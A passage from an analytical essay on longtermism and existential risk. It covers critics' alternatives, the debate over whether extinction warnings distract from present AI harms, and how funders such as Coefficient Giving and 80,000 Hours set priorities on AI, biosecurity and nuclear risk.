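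Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they say that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but can't properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI. Someone who cared only about human survival could accept this as a reason not to build AGI.

### Read's other long-termism

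In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?*, the philosopher Rupert Read calls himself a long-termist and wants people to plan for the seventh generation, and even for the seven-hundred-and-seventy-seventh. He calls the better-known version of longtermism "technotopian". In an article for The Conversation, he says concern about existential risk is justifiable, but technotopians have turned it into support for more growth, more surveillance and more of the technology that created the risks. Read thinks ecological collapse could be a "white swan", a disaster that everyone can see coming. He thinks the wisest plan might be to deliberately reduce humanity's technological power and move towards local economies, small farms and democratic control over new inventions.

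If powerful technology is likely to end humanity, longtermists have an especially strong reason to give it up for a while, because by Bostrom's calculations, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay in technological progress. Read disagrees with longtermists mainly about which technologies are dangerous and whether people could live well without them.

Read is less careful about what longtermists believe. He writes that some have argued that starvation in poor countries "doesn't matter so much", and quotes a 2013 doctoral thesis by Nick Beckstead, which Torres also criticises. Beckstead did write that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. This is an ugly conclusion, and it shows how judging lives by their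 effects on the future can favour the rich. But other things aren't equal. According to Our World in Data's figures, Britain is willing to spend about 200 times as much to save a life as the best charities need, so a donor should choose to save a British life only if it matters about 200 times as much.

Read and Torres both accuse longtermists of neglecting climate change, and Brennan thinks this dispute is really about facts. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, and from AI at one in ten. Brennan argues that a one-in-1,000 risk would be enough for a longtermist to consider drastic measures, such as temporarily banning aeroplanes, if AI and other threats didn't look even worse.

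That is only part of the explanation. Most of the harm from climate change will probably come from heat, drought and floods that humanity survives. Such harm looks small only when compared with the loss of the whole future. As with nuclear war, a longtermist may rank climate change lower than someone who counts only the next few generations, even if they agree about every probability.

### From hazards to vulnerability

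Cremer and Kemp have the most developed alternative. They would split the study of existential risk into four subjects. Two are mainly scientific, covering how likely global catastrophes are and what could lead to extinction. The other two are philosophical, covering whether extinction would be bad and what kinds of society would be good. People who disagree about the philosophy could still work together on the science. Journalists often misreport Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, and keeping the subjects apart might also prevent that mistake.

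Cremer and Kemp would also change how existential risk is studied. Researchers in the field usually list hazards, such as engineered viruses, and ask whether each could destroy humanity. Climate scientists and disaster planners look at the hazard, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability once exposed, and the damage their response might do. A moderate volcanic eruption couldn't end the species, but in the wrong place it could damage infrastructure that much of the world relies on. Spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the Earth may look fairly safe, but temperatures would rise sharply if a war stopped the spraying for long enough. So Cremer and Kemp would ask how much each process adds to the chance of extinction, given the state of the world, instead of asking whether it is an existential risk.

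This can change priorities. Suppose an eruption, a solar storm and a regional nuclear war each have a 2% chance per century of disrupting food supplies worldwide, and that such a disruption has a 30% chance of causing a global catastrophe. Each hazard then adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk. Halving the chance of war removes 0.3 points. Food reserves that halve the chance of a disruption becoming a catastrophe remove 0.9 points, three times as much, although a lack of food reserves would not appear on any list of hazards.

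But the method still needs probabilities, and AI shows why this is a problem. If AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and food reserves wouldn't help in one, then safety work that removes a fifth of the danger is slightly better than the reserves. If the chance is 0.5%, the reserves are nine times better. Thorstad similarly argues that doubts about AI risk make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive.

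Cremer and Kemp distrust such estimates. They warn that a field looking for one hazard that could kill everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and suggest that researchers ignore risks below a threshold of plausibility. But applying that threshold requires at least a rough idea of each risk's probability. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* makes the more modest proposal that researchers rank the methods behind each estimate, consult experts more widely and state how confident they are. This would make a ranking of risks more honest, but the order would often still depend on a guess.

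The critics also want researchers to study who creates the hazards. Kemp writes of "agents of doom", such as armed forces, fossil-fuel companies and big technology firms. Cremer and Kemp noticed that Ord recommended research on making AGI safe instead of stopping or delaying it, while people in the same field were willing to consider banning dangerous biological research. They suspected that many longtermists assume nobody can stop a powerful technology. They cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification as a counterexample, since research seems to have declined afterward. This is only one example, and armies and companies never stood to gain as much from weather modification as they do from AI. The criticism is also dated, now that Yudkowsky and Soares are demanding a global ban.

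Other critics give less help in choosing between risks. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes Gebru's institute as envisioning equity and redistributed power, with AI as neither an existential threat nor an engine of growth. This vision could guide AI policy, but it can't help a government choose between pandemics and asteroids. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and recommends deliberative democracy, Indigenous wisdom and attunement to nature. Brennan replies that for most of history only half of children lived to 15, compared with 96% today, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need intensive care.

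Cremer and Kemp would let citizens judge which policies to adopt. Researchers would survey people around the world and put proposals to citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people hear evidence and debate before they decide. In support, Cremer and Kemp cite a model by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers beats a less diverse group whose members are individually better. But everyone in that model agrees on what counts as a good solution, which people deciding humanity's future would disagree about. Cremer and Kemp are more convincing when they describe democracy as a check on extreme policies. They think it very unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia.

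The same citizens might not give extinction much special weight either. In the survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, fewer than a quarter of people, without prompting, thought extinction uniquely bad. The unborn also have no lobby, as Jonas complained, so an assembly could neglect them simply because they are absent.

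## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Many of these critics also make a more practical complaint, that talk of extinction leads people to neglect the harm AI is already doing. This argument became prominent in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

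The editorial said that talk of doomsday, like a magician's sleight of hand, draws attention away from the real issues. It argued that technology companies benefit from this talk because the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investors and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that a small group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied with the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency-room doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is much worse. Price, who had helped run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, thinks a technology that could end the species should have at most about a one in ten million chance of doing so, roughly the chance of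 a serious accident on a commercial flight. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 with the space shuttle, while NASA engineers thought the real figure was nearer one in 100. In 1986 the shuttle Challenger exploded after managers overruled a supplier's engineers, who had warned about its seals.

This principle doesn't depend on future generations. A one-in-a-million chance of losing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. One objection is that, under this principle, a sufficiently lurid story could stop people from doing anything at all. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. So *Nature* needed much better grounds for dismissing the danger. But Price hasn't refuted the claim about distraction, because a real danger can still draw attention away from something else. He recommends caring about both kinds of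 risk, and accepts that time and money are finite.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected to the May statement on different grounds. It argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that the world already faced a pandemic, climate change and an imminent threat of nuclear war because of the war in Ukraine. It added that if the signatories thought current AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. That point is more awkward for the company heads than for anyone who thinks the danger is ten years away and will take ten years to prepare for.

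### Who is supposed to be distracted?

People who make the complaint don't always say whose attention they mean. There are at least four possibilities, and any of them could be true without the others.

| Whose attention | What should happen if the claim is true | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The public's | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs | Experiments that expose some people to warnings and others to none |
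| News outlets' | Stories about extinction replace stories about present harms | Counts of stories over time |
| Governments' | Legislators pass fewer or weaker laws on present harms | A comparison with what they would otherwise have passed |
| Researchers' | Scientists and money leave work on present harms | Records of careers and grants |

A House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee also said that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. An essay from the Oxford Internet Institute makes the broader claim that focusing on imagined long-term risks does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects today.

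### What do people worry about after reading about extinction?

The claim about the public is the easiest to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

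Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and an asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level after correcting for that number.

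| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

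Only one of these results supports the distraction claim. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. This effect narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance and disappeared in the larger June sample. In February, reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm as well, which counts against the claim. In June, participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

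This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But participants read the headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, so the experiments can't show what years of such coverage would do. Rating scales also let people score both dangers highly, whereas a parliament has to divide its limited time between them. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones.

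### What do journalists write about?

If news outlets had largely stopped covering present harms in favor of extinction, the change should be easy to see. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that described a negative effect of AI and used GPT-4o to sort the effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

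| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as sexual abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 of these articles mentioned existential risk. Even if each one replaced an article about something else, there would have been only about 8% more of those other articles without them. So extinction can't have crowded out much coverage of present harms as a whole, though it might have crowded out a particular subject. The Oxford essay criticises data centres' use of energy and water, and journalists wrote about existential risk almost four times as often as about all the environmental effects of AI combined. But there is no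 sign that they would have written about water if they hadn't been writing about extinction.

The counts are rough. The researchers checked a sample of 1,060 of GPT-4o's labels and judged about 15% to be wrong and irrelevant. They also had to leave out paywalled articles. Most importantly, a single average for nearly three years can't show whether coverage of present harms fell when coverage of extinction rose, and it gives a front-page story the same weight as a passing mention.

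*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study, of news in six countries, shows why the choice of categories matters. It groups extinction with ordinary failures and unreliable systems. In the United States, 20% of articles fell into this category, compared with 37% for socioeconomic and environmental harms. Within the category, right-wing outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. The 27-country study found a similar but modest difference, with existential risk in 9.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 6.8% from left-wing ones.

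### Have laws or research suffered?

We can't observe which laws would have passed in the past few years without warnings of extinction. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) instead break the argument that these warnings distract from present harms into steps. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, gives executives too much influence, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each of these effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

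Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT could explain both this growth and the fear of AI. Executives are prominent in debates about AI, as they are in debates about other industries, though tobacco and energy companies usually tried to make their products look safer than they were. Frightening people about its own product would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, since frightened people may well demand more regulation.

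Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on immediate problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Newsom argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. These examples show that politicians have not stopped dealing with present harms, but they don't show that politicians did as much as they would have done without the talk of extinction. Legislators and lobbyists spent a lot of time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and some of them might have spent it on something else. Biden's order is also weaker evidence than it was, because President Trump has since rescinded it. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a March 2023 open letter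 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. A regulator with twenty inspectors can't do everything, and making companies clean up their training data to reduce bias could be useless against a system that tries to escape human control.

The research version of the complaint is partly about people. In a survey of the dispute, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that researchers who work on present harms think the other side has been better organised, better at recruiting students, and better at getting sympathisers into influential jobs. Some people on the other side deny that there is any imbalance. Swoboda and colleagues mention that AI ethics organisations have kept their funding, but this can't settle the matter, because those organisations might have grown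 faster if donors had not been worried about extinction. (How longtermist donors have divided their money is a separate question.)

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, concludes that the dispute is still open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's findings as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but says they don't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. That seems right. The tests so far count against the complaint, but they mostly concern public opinion, which is probably not where the effect would matter most.

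### What does move the public?

The distraction claim depends on people finding the idea of extinction gripping. Many people do think extinction is possible, but few of them seem to do much about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who thought it was likely and did name AI. So voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top issue.

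"Don't care" is a little unfair, since a voter who cares about AI might still put it third, after the cost of living and health care. But other polls also suggest that nearer harms worry more people than extinction does. YouGov asked Americans about technology in general and found that 41% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation and 83% for privacy. Even among people who had worked in the technology industry, only 43% were concerned about human extinction. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

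Some campaigners have concluded that they should talk about extinction less. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about existential risk have not produced a lasting public movement because people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health instead. They work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in getting this right. However, a message that raises concern in a survey may not persuade anyone to attend a meeting. If they are right, someone who wants strict rules on AI because it might kill everyone could win more support by talking about jobs.

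Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with more ordinary harms, which doesn't test Alexander's advice to talk about extinction without bringing in future generations. To test that, researchers would have to compare a warning that AI might kill you and your family with a warning that trillions of people might never be born.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, come closer to testing the effect of longtermist ideas. In their survey, which Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% or 77% depending on the prompt. The 2,507 participants were members of the British and American public and British students, and they generally thought that humanity should prevent extinction.

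More people also found extinction uniquely bad when the species was an animal rather than our own. This fits the idea that people think mainly about the deaths when the victims are human. With animals, it may be easier to notice that something besides the individual animals is lost when the last one dies, as Frick would expect.

Longtermist ideas can change what people think about extinction fairly quickly. But the jump to 77% depends on people accepting a very optimistic description of the future, and it measures how they compare two catastrophes, not their willingness to do anything about either. People in these studies already wanted to prevent extinction before anyone mentioned the long term. Reminding them of the long term might make them more willing to pay for a refuge, which only makes sense if the last survivors matter a great deal, but it may make little difference to whether they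 support safety tests for AI.

### Does anyone have to choose?

Bristow and colleagues think the quarrel rests partly on a caricature, in which one camp cares about social harms now and the other about human extinction later. Calling one concern short-term and the other long-term is misleading, because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and some people who worry about losing control of AI think it could do serious damage within a decade. Both camps distrust the companies, want outside regulation and often support the same policies. Bristow and colleagues say the camps do differ in their values, since research on extinction tends to reflect utilitarian values and includes future generations, while research on present harms gives priority to people who are already disadvantaged. But an AI system that killed everyone would kill disadvantaged people too, so this difference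 can't explain much of the quarrel unless the two camps also disagree about how likely extinction is.

People who disagree about extinction from AI may differ more in their predictions than in their values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract guests' arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82% contradicted each other, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs. The contradictions about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether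 people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, and the software had to infer values that speakers often left unstated. If the pattern is typical, though, persuading everybody to drop longtermism would leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved.

Present harms can also make later catastrophes more likely, which is a further reason not to choose between addressing one or the other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) borrows the idea of a risk factor from Ord. A war between great powers, for example, might not end humanity by itself, but it could lead governments to build and use weapons that would. Similarly, countries that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and invest in autonomous weapons, even if no AI system is more intelligent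 than a person. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* reaches a similar conclusion from a more sceptical starting point, arguing that a flawed and not very intelligent system could cause a disaster if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) also argues that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction.

Shulman and Thornley's example of an engineered outbreak can show how this might work. In their example, an outbreak has a 10% chance of happening and then a 10% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. If AI-generated lies about vaccines raised the second number to, say, 12%, the overall risk would rise to 1.2%. Someone who fights those lies because they are hurting people now would also be reducing the risk of catastrophe. But someone who wanted to reduce that risk as cheaply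 as possible might get more from better vaccines or stricter laboratories.

Other present harms have hardly any connection with extinction. A bank that uses a biased algorithm to turn down mortgage applicants treats them unjustly, but it doesn't make an engineered plague more likely. If officials took bias seriously only when it might contribute to a catastrophe, they would neglect the people the critics are worried about. Some of the paths that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe also depend on Ord's broad definition of existential catastrophe. Mass surveillance could help bring about a permanent dystopia, which counts under that definition even if everybody survives. Someone who cares only about survival will need another reason to oppose it, though there are good ones.

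Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, define AI safety research as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whether the harm is a stolen password or a war. Many researchers say they accept a similar definition, but they often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the field's boundary matters because it affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them politicians invite to give advice. They want people who work on social harms and people who work on catastrophes to take part in the same political discussions, and they want everyone to judge each project on its merits.

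The broad definition would make it harder to ignore ordinary harms just because they aren't catastrophic. It is also neutral about future generations, so a longtermist and someone who counts only the living could both use it. But a government department that adopts it still has to decide how to divide its staff between studying bioweapons and studying mortgages.

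## How far has longtermism set the priorities of funders?

A few private donors pay for much of the work on catastrophic risks. The largest are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through the foundation Good Ventures. Their adviser, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said it wanted to help more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

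In 2021, Open Philanthropy divided its grants between two teams. The Global Health and Wellbeing team asked how much a grant would improve health or wellbeing. The longtermist team, which handled AI and biosecurity, asked how much a grant would raise the chance of "a very long-lasting, positive future".

The longtermist purpose is explicit, but most of Open Philanthropy's money went to other causes. In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2023), put the longtermist share at roughly 30% of its total giving through 2022.

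### Where the money goes now

Spending on AI has since grown fast. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

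This hasn't deprived global health of funding. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million for people and farm animals in 2025, about as much as AI and biosecurity received together. According to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion in July 2026. GiveWell calls this "near-term" but gives no schedule, so it isn't directly comparable with a year's spending on AI.

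The other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $35 million in grants, mostly for AI safety and all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The total in the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* was about $20 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, typically around $25,000. They have totaled $20 million since 2017, about half of it for AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. For nuclear risk, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists $5.4 million from a group of foundations.

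| Funder and purpose | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |
| Coefficient Giving, people and farm animals | – | Over $400 million | – |
| GiveWell, global health, from all donors | – | $418 million | About $1 billion expected |
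| Survival and Flourishing Fund, all purposes | $20 million | $35 million | – |
| Longview Philanthropy, all purposes | – | Over $50 million | – |
| Nuclear consortium, first round | – | – | $5.4 million |

(The rows overlap, because some of GiveWell's money comes from Coefficient.)

### What the collapse of FTX changed

For most of 2022, Open Philanthropy expected to become the smaller of two big funders. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set up the Future Fund to work mainly on catastrophic risks, and Open Philanthropy predicted that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars. FTX collapsed that November, and its fraud came to light. Some of the Future Fund's grantees had made plans around money that never arrived, and others had to return money.

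Open Philanthropy then reconsidered how to divide its budget. Berger (2024) explains in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that his staff usually assume logarithmic returns, as Greaves and Tarsney did, so halving the money in a field doubles the value of the next dollar. The loss of the Future Fund had cut the money they expected for catastrophic risks by more than half, so the next dollar spent there should do more than twice as much good as before.

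Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen by about half in 2022, so it raised its standard for grants. The change affected health more than catastrophic risk, because most health grants were close to the minimum and a small rise ruled out many of them. Estimates for catastrophic risk grants were more often far above or far below the standard. Berger therefore planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risk over a few years and to cut support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year. GiveWell's success in attracting other donors was another reason for the cut.

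A donor who had never heard of longtermism could follow all of this reasoning, but it only shows whether to raise or lower a budget when circumstances change. How much to spend on catastrophic risk in the first place depends on how many people the donor counts.

### When did the word disappear?

Berger's review of 10 May 2023 still referred to "our Longtermism portfolio". By that autumn, an Open Philanthropy newsletter was advertising jobs in its "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio". Open Philanthropy confirmed the change in a March 2024 footnote, explaining that AI and biological risks "aren't only 'long-term' issues" and could both threaten many people's lives in the near future. The team called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" became "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

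Other organisations made similar changes. Longview's public Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. However, Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate, still described the fund's purpose as safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity".

In *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, Barnes (2023) guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of the shift from talking about longtermism to talking about global catastrophic risks (GCR). He accepted that the new language might attract more money and people, but thought it hid the difference between a disaster that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone, and left out how good the future would be. He also found it somewhat deceptive to give people one reason for the work while privately holding another.

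Several people replied that they did hold the other reason. One worked on technical AI safety and wasn't a longtermist. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said she had drafted her own case for the change in summer 2022, before FTX collapsed, and that shorter AI timelines had since strengthened it. She thought people doing outreach often cared mainly about AI risk and used longtermist terms out of habit.

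A researcher at Giving What We Can also denied that its new label, meant to cover both kinds of donor, had anything to do with public relations. He said the organization was still willing to recommend projects that made sense *only* to a longtermist. That answers the charge of deception well, but it also means the new label alone wouldn't rule out any grants.

Open Philanthropy changed its language again in October 2025, when its programme on "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" became "Navigating Transformative AI". Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that the new name better describes the full range of the work, though the vast majority of it still aims to prevent catastrophe. A footnote adds that Open Philanthropy could have described some of the rest as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes". This is closer to MacAskill's concern with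 the quality of the future than to a concern with survival.

### Why 80,000 Hours chose AI

80,000 Hours gives career advice, so it directs people more than money. In 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives three main reasons. AGI by 2030 had come to look plausible, much sooner than most of the organization's staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people could still influence them. And 80,000 Hours thought it was well placed to help more people do so in time.

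None of these reasons refers to future generations. But 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, when hardly anyone expected AGI so soon, and it still describes its aim as doing the most good "over the long term". It also denies that its values have changed. So longtermism may help explain why AI was at the top of its list, while the new forecasts explain why it stopped spending much time on the other problems.

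It now does little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and admits that this will leave those areas more neglected. It suggests that someone else might start an organisation to advise people on biosecurity or nuclear security.

### Would someone who counts only the living make the same grants?

Open Philanthropy's standard for health grants in 2024 was roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50. A donor who counts only people already alive could hold every grant to that standard. If extinction would take about 40 years from each of eight billion people, it would cost them 320 billion years of life. (The calculation is not Coefficient's.)

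The largest AI safety grant that Coefficient Giving has made is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. At $50 a year, it has to save 3.2 million years of life:

3.2 million ÷ 320 billion = 1 in 100,000

So the grant passes if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.001 percentage points. The same calculation gives a threshold for each of the smaller grants, except that the one for nuclear war uses a figure of five billion deaths.

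| Grant | What it pays for | Would the donor make it? |
|---|---|---|
| $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation | Bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | Yes |
| $160 million to Resolution | Research on AI alignment | If it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 |
| $1.5 million to SecureDNA | Screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people making dangerous viruses | If it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 11 million |
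| $440,000 to Inter Mediate | Ways for nuclear rivals to communicate in a crisis | If it lowers the chance of a full-scale nuclear war by 1 in 23 million |
| $200,000 to the Center on Long-Term Risk | Research on preventing astronomical suffering | No |

The bednet grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has ever made, and GiveWell shared the cost. The donor would probably fund SecureDNA and Inter Mediate too. Both need only a very small effect to be worth funding, and they could also prevent disasters that kill millions of people but not everyone.

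Whether the $160 million grant is worthwhile for the donor is a close call, because estimates of its effect differ. Shulman and Thornley's best guess was that their programme would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points for $400 billion. At that rate, the grant would achieve only a fifth of the risk reduction the donor needs. The old 80,000 Hours estimate that Lifland used, a fall of 0.1 percentage points for $3 billion, gives about five times what the donor needs. A longtermist who expects 100 trillion future people can ignore this disagreement, because they would find the grant worthwhile with less than a ten-thousandth of the reduction the donor needs.

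Whether a donor counts future generations matters more as budgets grow. If returns are logarithmic, six times as much money for AI safety makes the next dollar a sixth as valuable. A donor who counts only the living would eventually stop funding it, long before a longtermist would. But if AI has become much more dangerous or the field now has much better projects, the next dollar may be worth more than it was in 2024. Coefficient thinks it is finding more projects worth funding, and says it still turns down many good ones.

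The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for the Center on Long-Term Risk is the clearest case of a grant that only a longtermist would make. Longview's Digital Sentience Fund is a less clear case. Its manager said on the Effective Altruism Forum that the goal is to make the long-term future go well if AI doesn't take over, through work on the wellbeing of AI systems. A donor who thought today's systems might already be conscious could want some of the same research, though perhaps not for the sake of the long-term future.

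The donor would also want some things that these funders barely support. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters studies how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. Feeding survivors would directly help living people, but in its 2025 round the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended just $30,000 for the group, a fiftieth of what it recommended for SecureDNA. Perhaps the evaluators doubted that the group could use more.

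### Nuclear risk and the choice of words

If the new label had changed Open Philanthropy's priorities, work on nuclear war should have gained the most, because by Ord's estimates nuclear war threatens people alive today much more than it threatens humanity's long-term potential.

Nuclear security gained very little from Open Philanthropy. By 2025, the organisation's website listed several global catastrophic risk programmes, including AI, biosecurity, forecasting and capacity building, but none for nuclear weapons. Open Philanthropy did give Longview $500,000 over two years for its nuclear grantmaking. Meanwhile, the MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, had decided to leave the field.

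Longview and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, have tried to fill some of the gap. They helped to found the nuclear consortium. Its first call drew nearly 500 applications and funded 12, which together received a thirtieth of the amount granted to Resolution. Founders Pledge also says it has become one of the largest funders of unofficial talks on catastrophic risks, including talks between the United States, China and Russia. Its whole catastrophic risk programme raised $10.8 million in 2025, and part of that went into a fund for patient philanthropy, which the donor in the test would drop.

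The funders' neglect of nuclear war doesn't prove that they are still longtermists. Governments have worked on nuclear weapons for 80 years, so a private dollar might do more good elsewhere, and someone who expects transformative AI within a few years may think AI is far more dangerous than Ord's 10% estimate suggests. But after the name change in 2023, grants went to almost exactly the same subjects as they had under the longtermist team. The large changes since then have followed shifts in AI forecasts and in the amount of money available.

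### Does it matter that there are so few donors?

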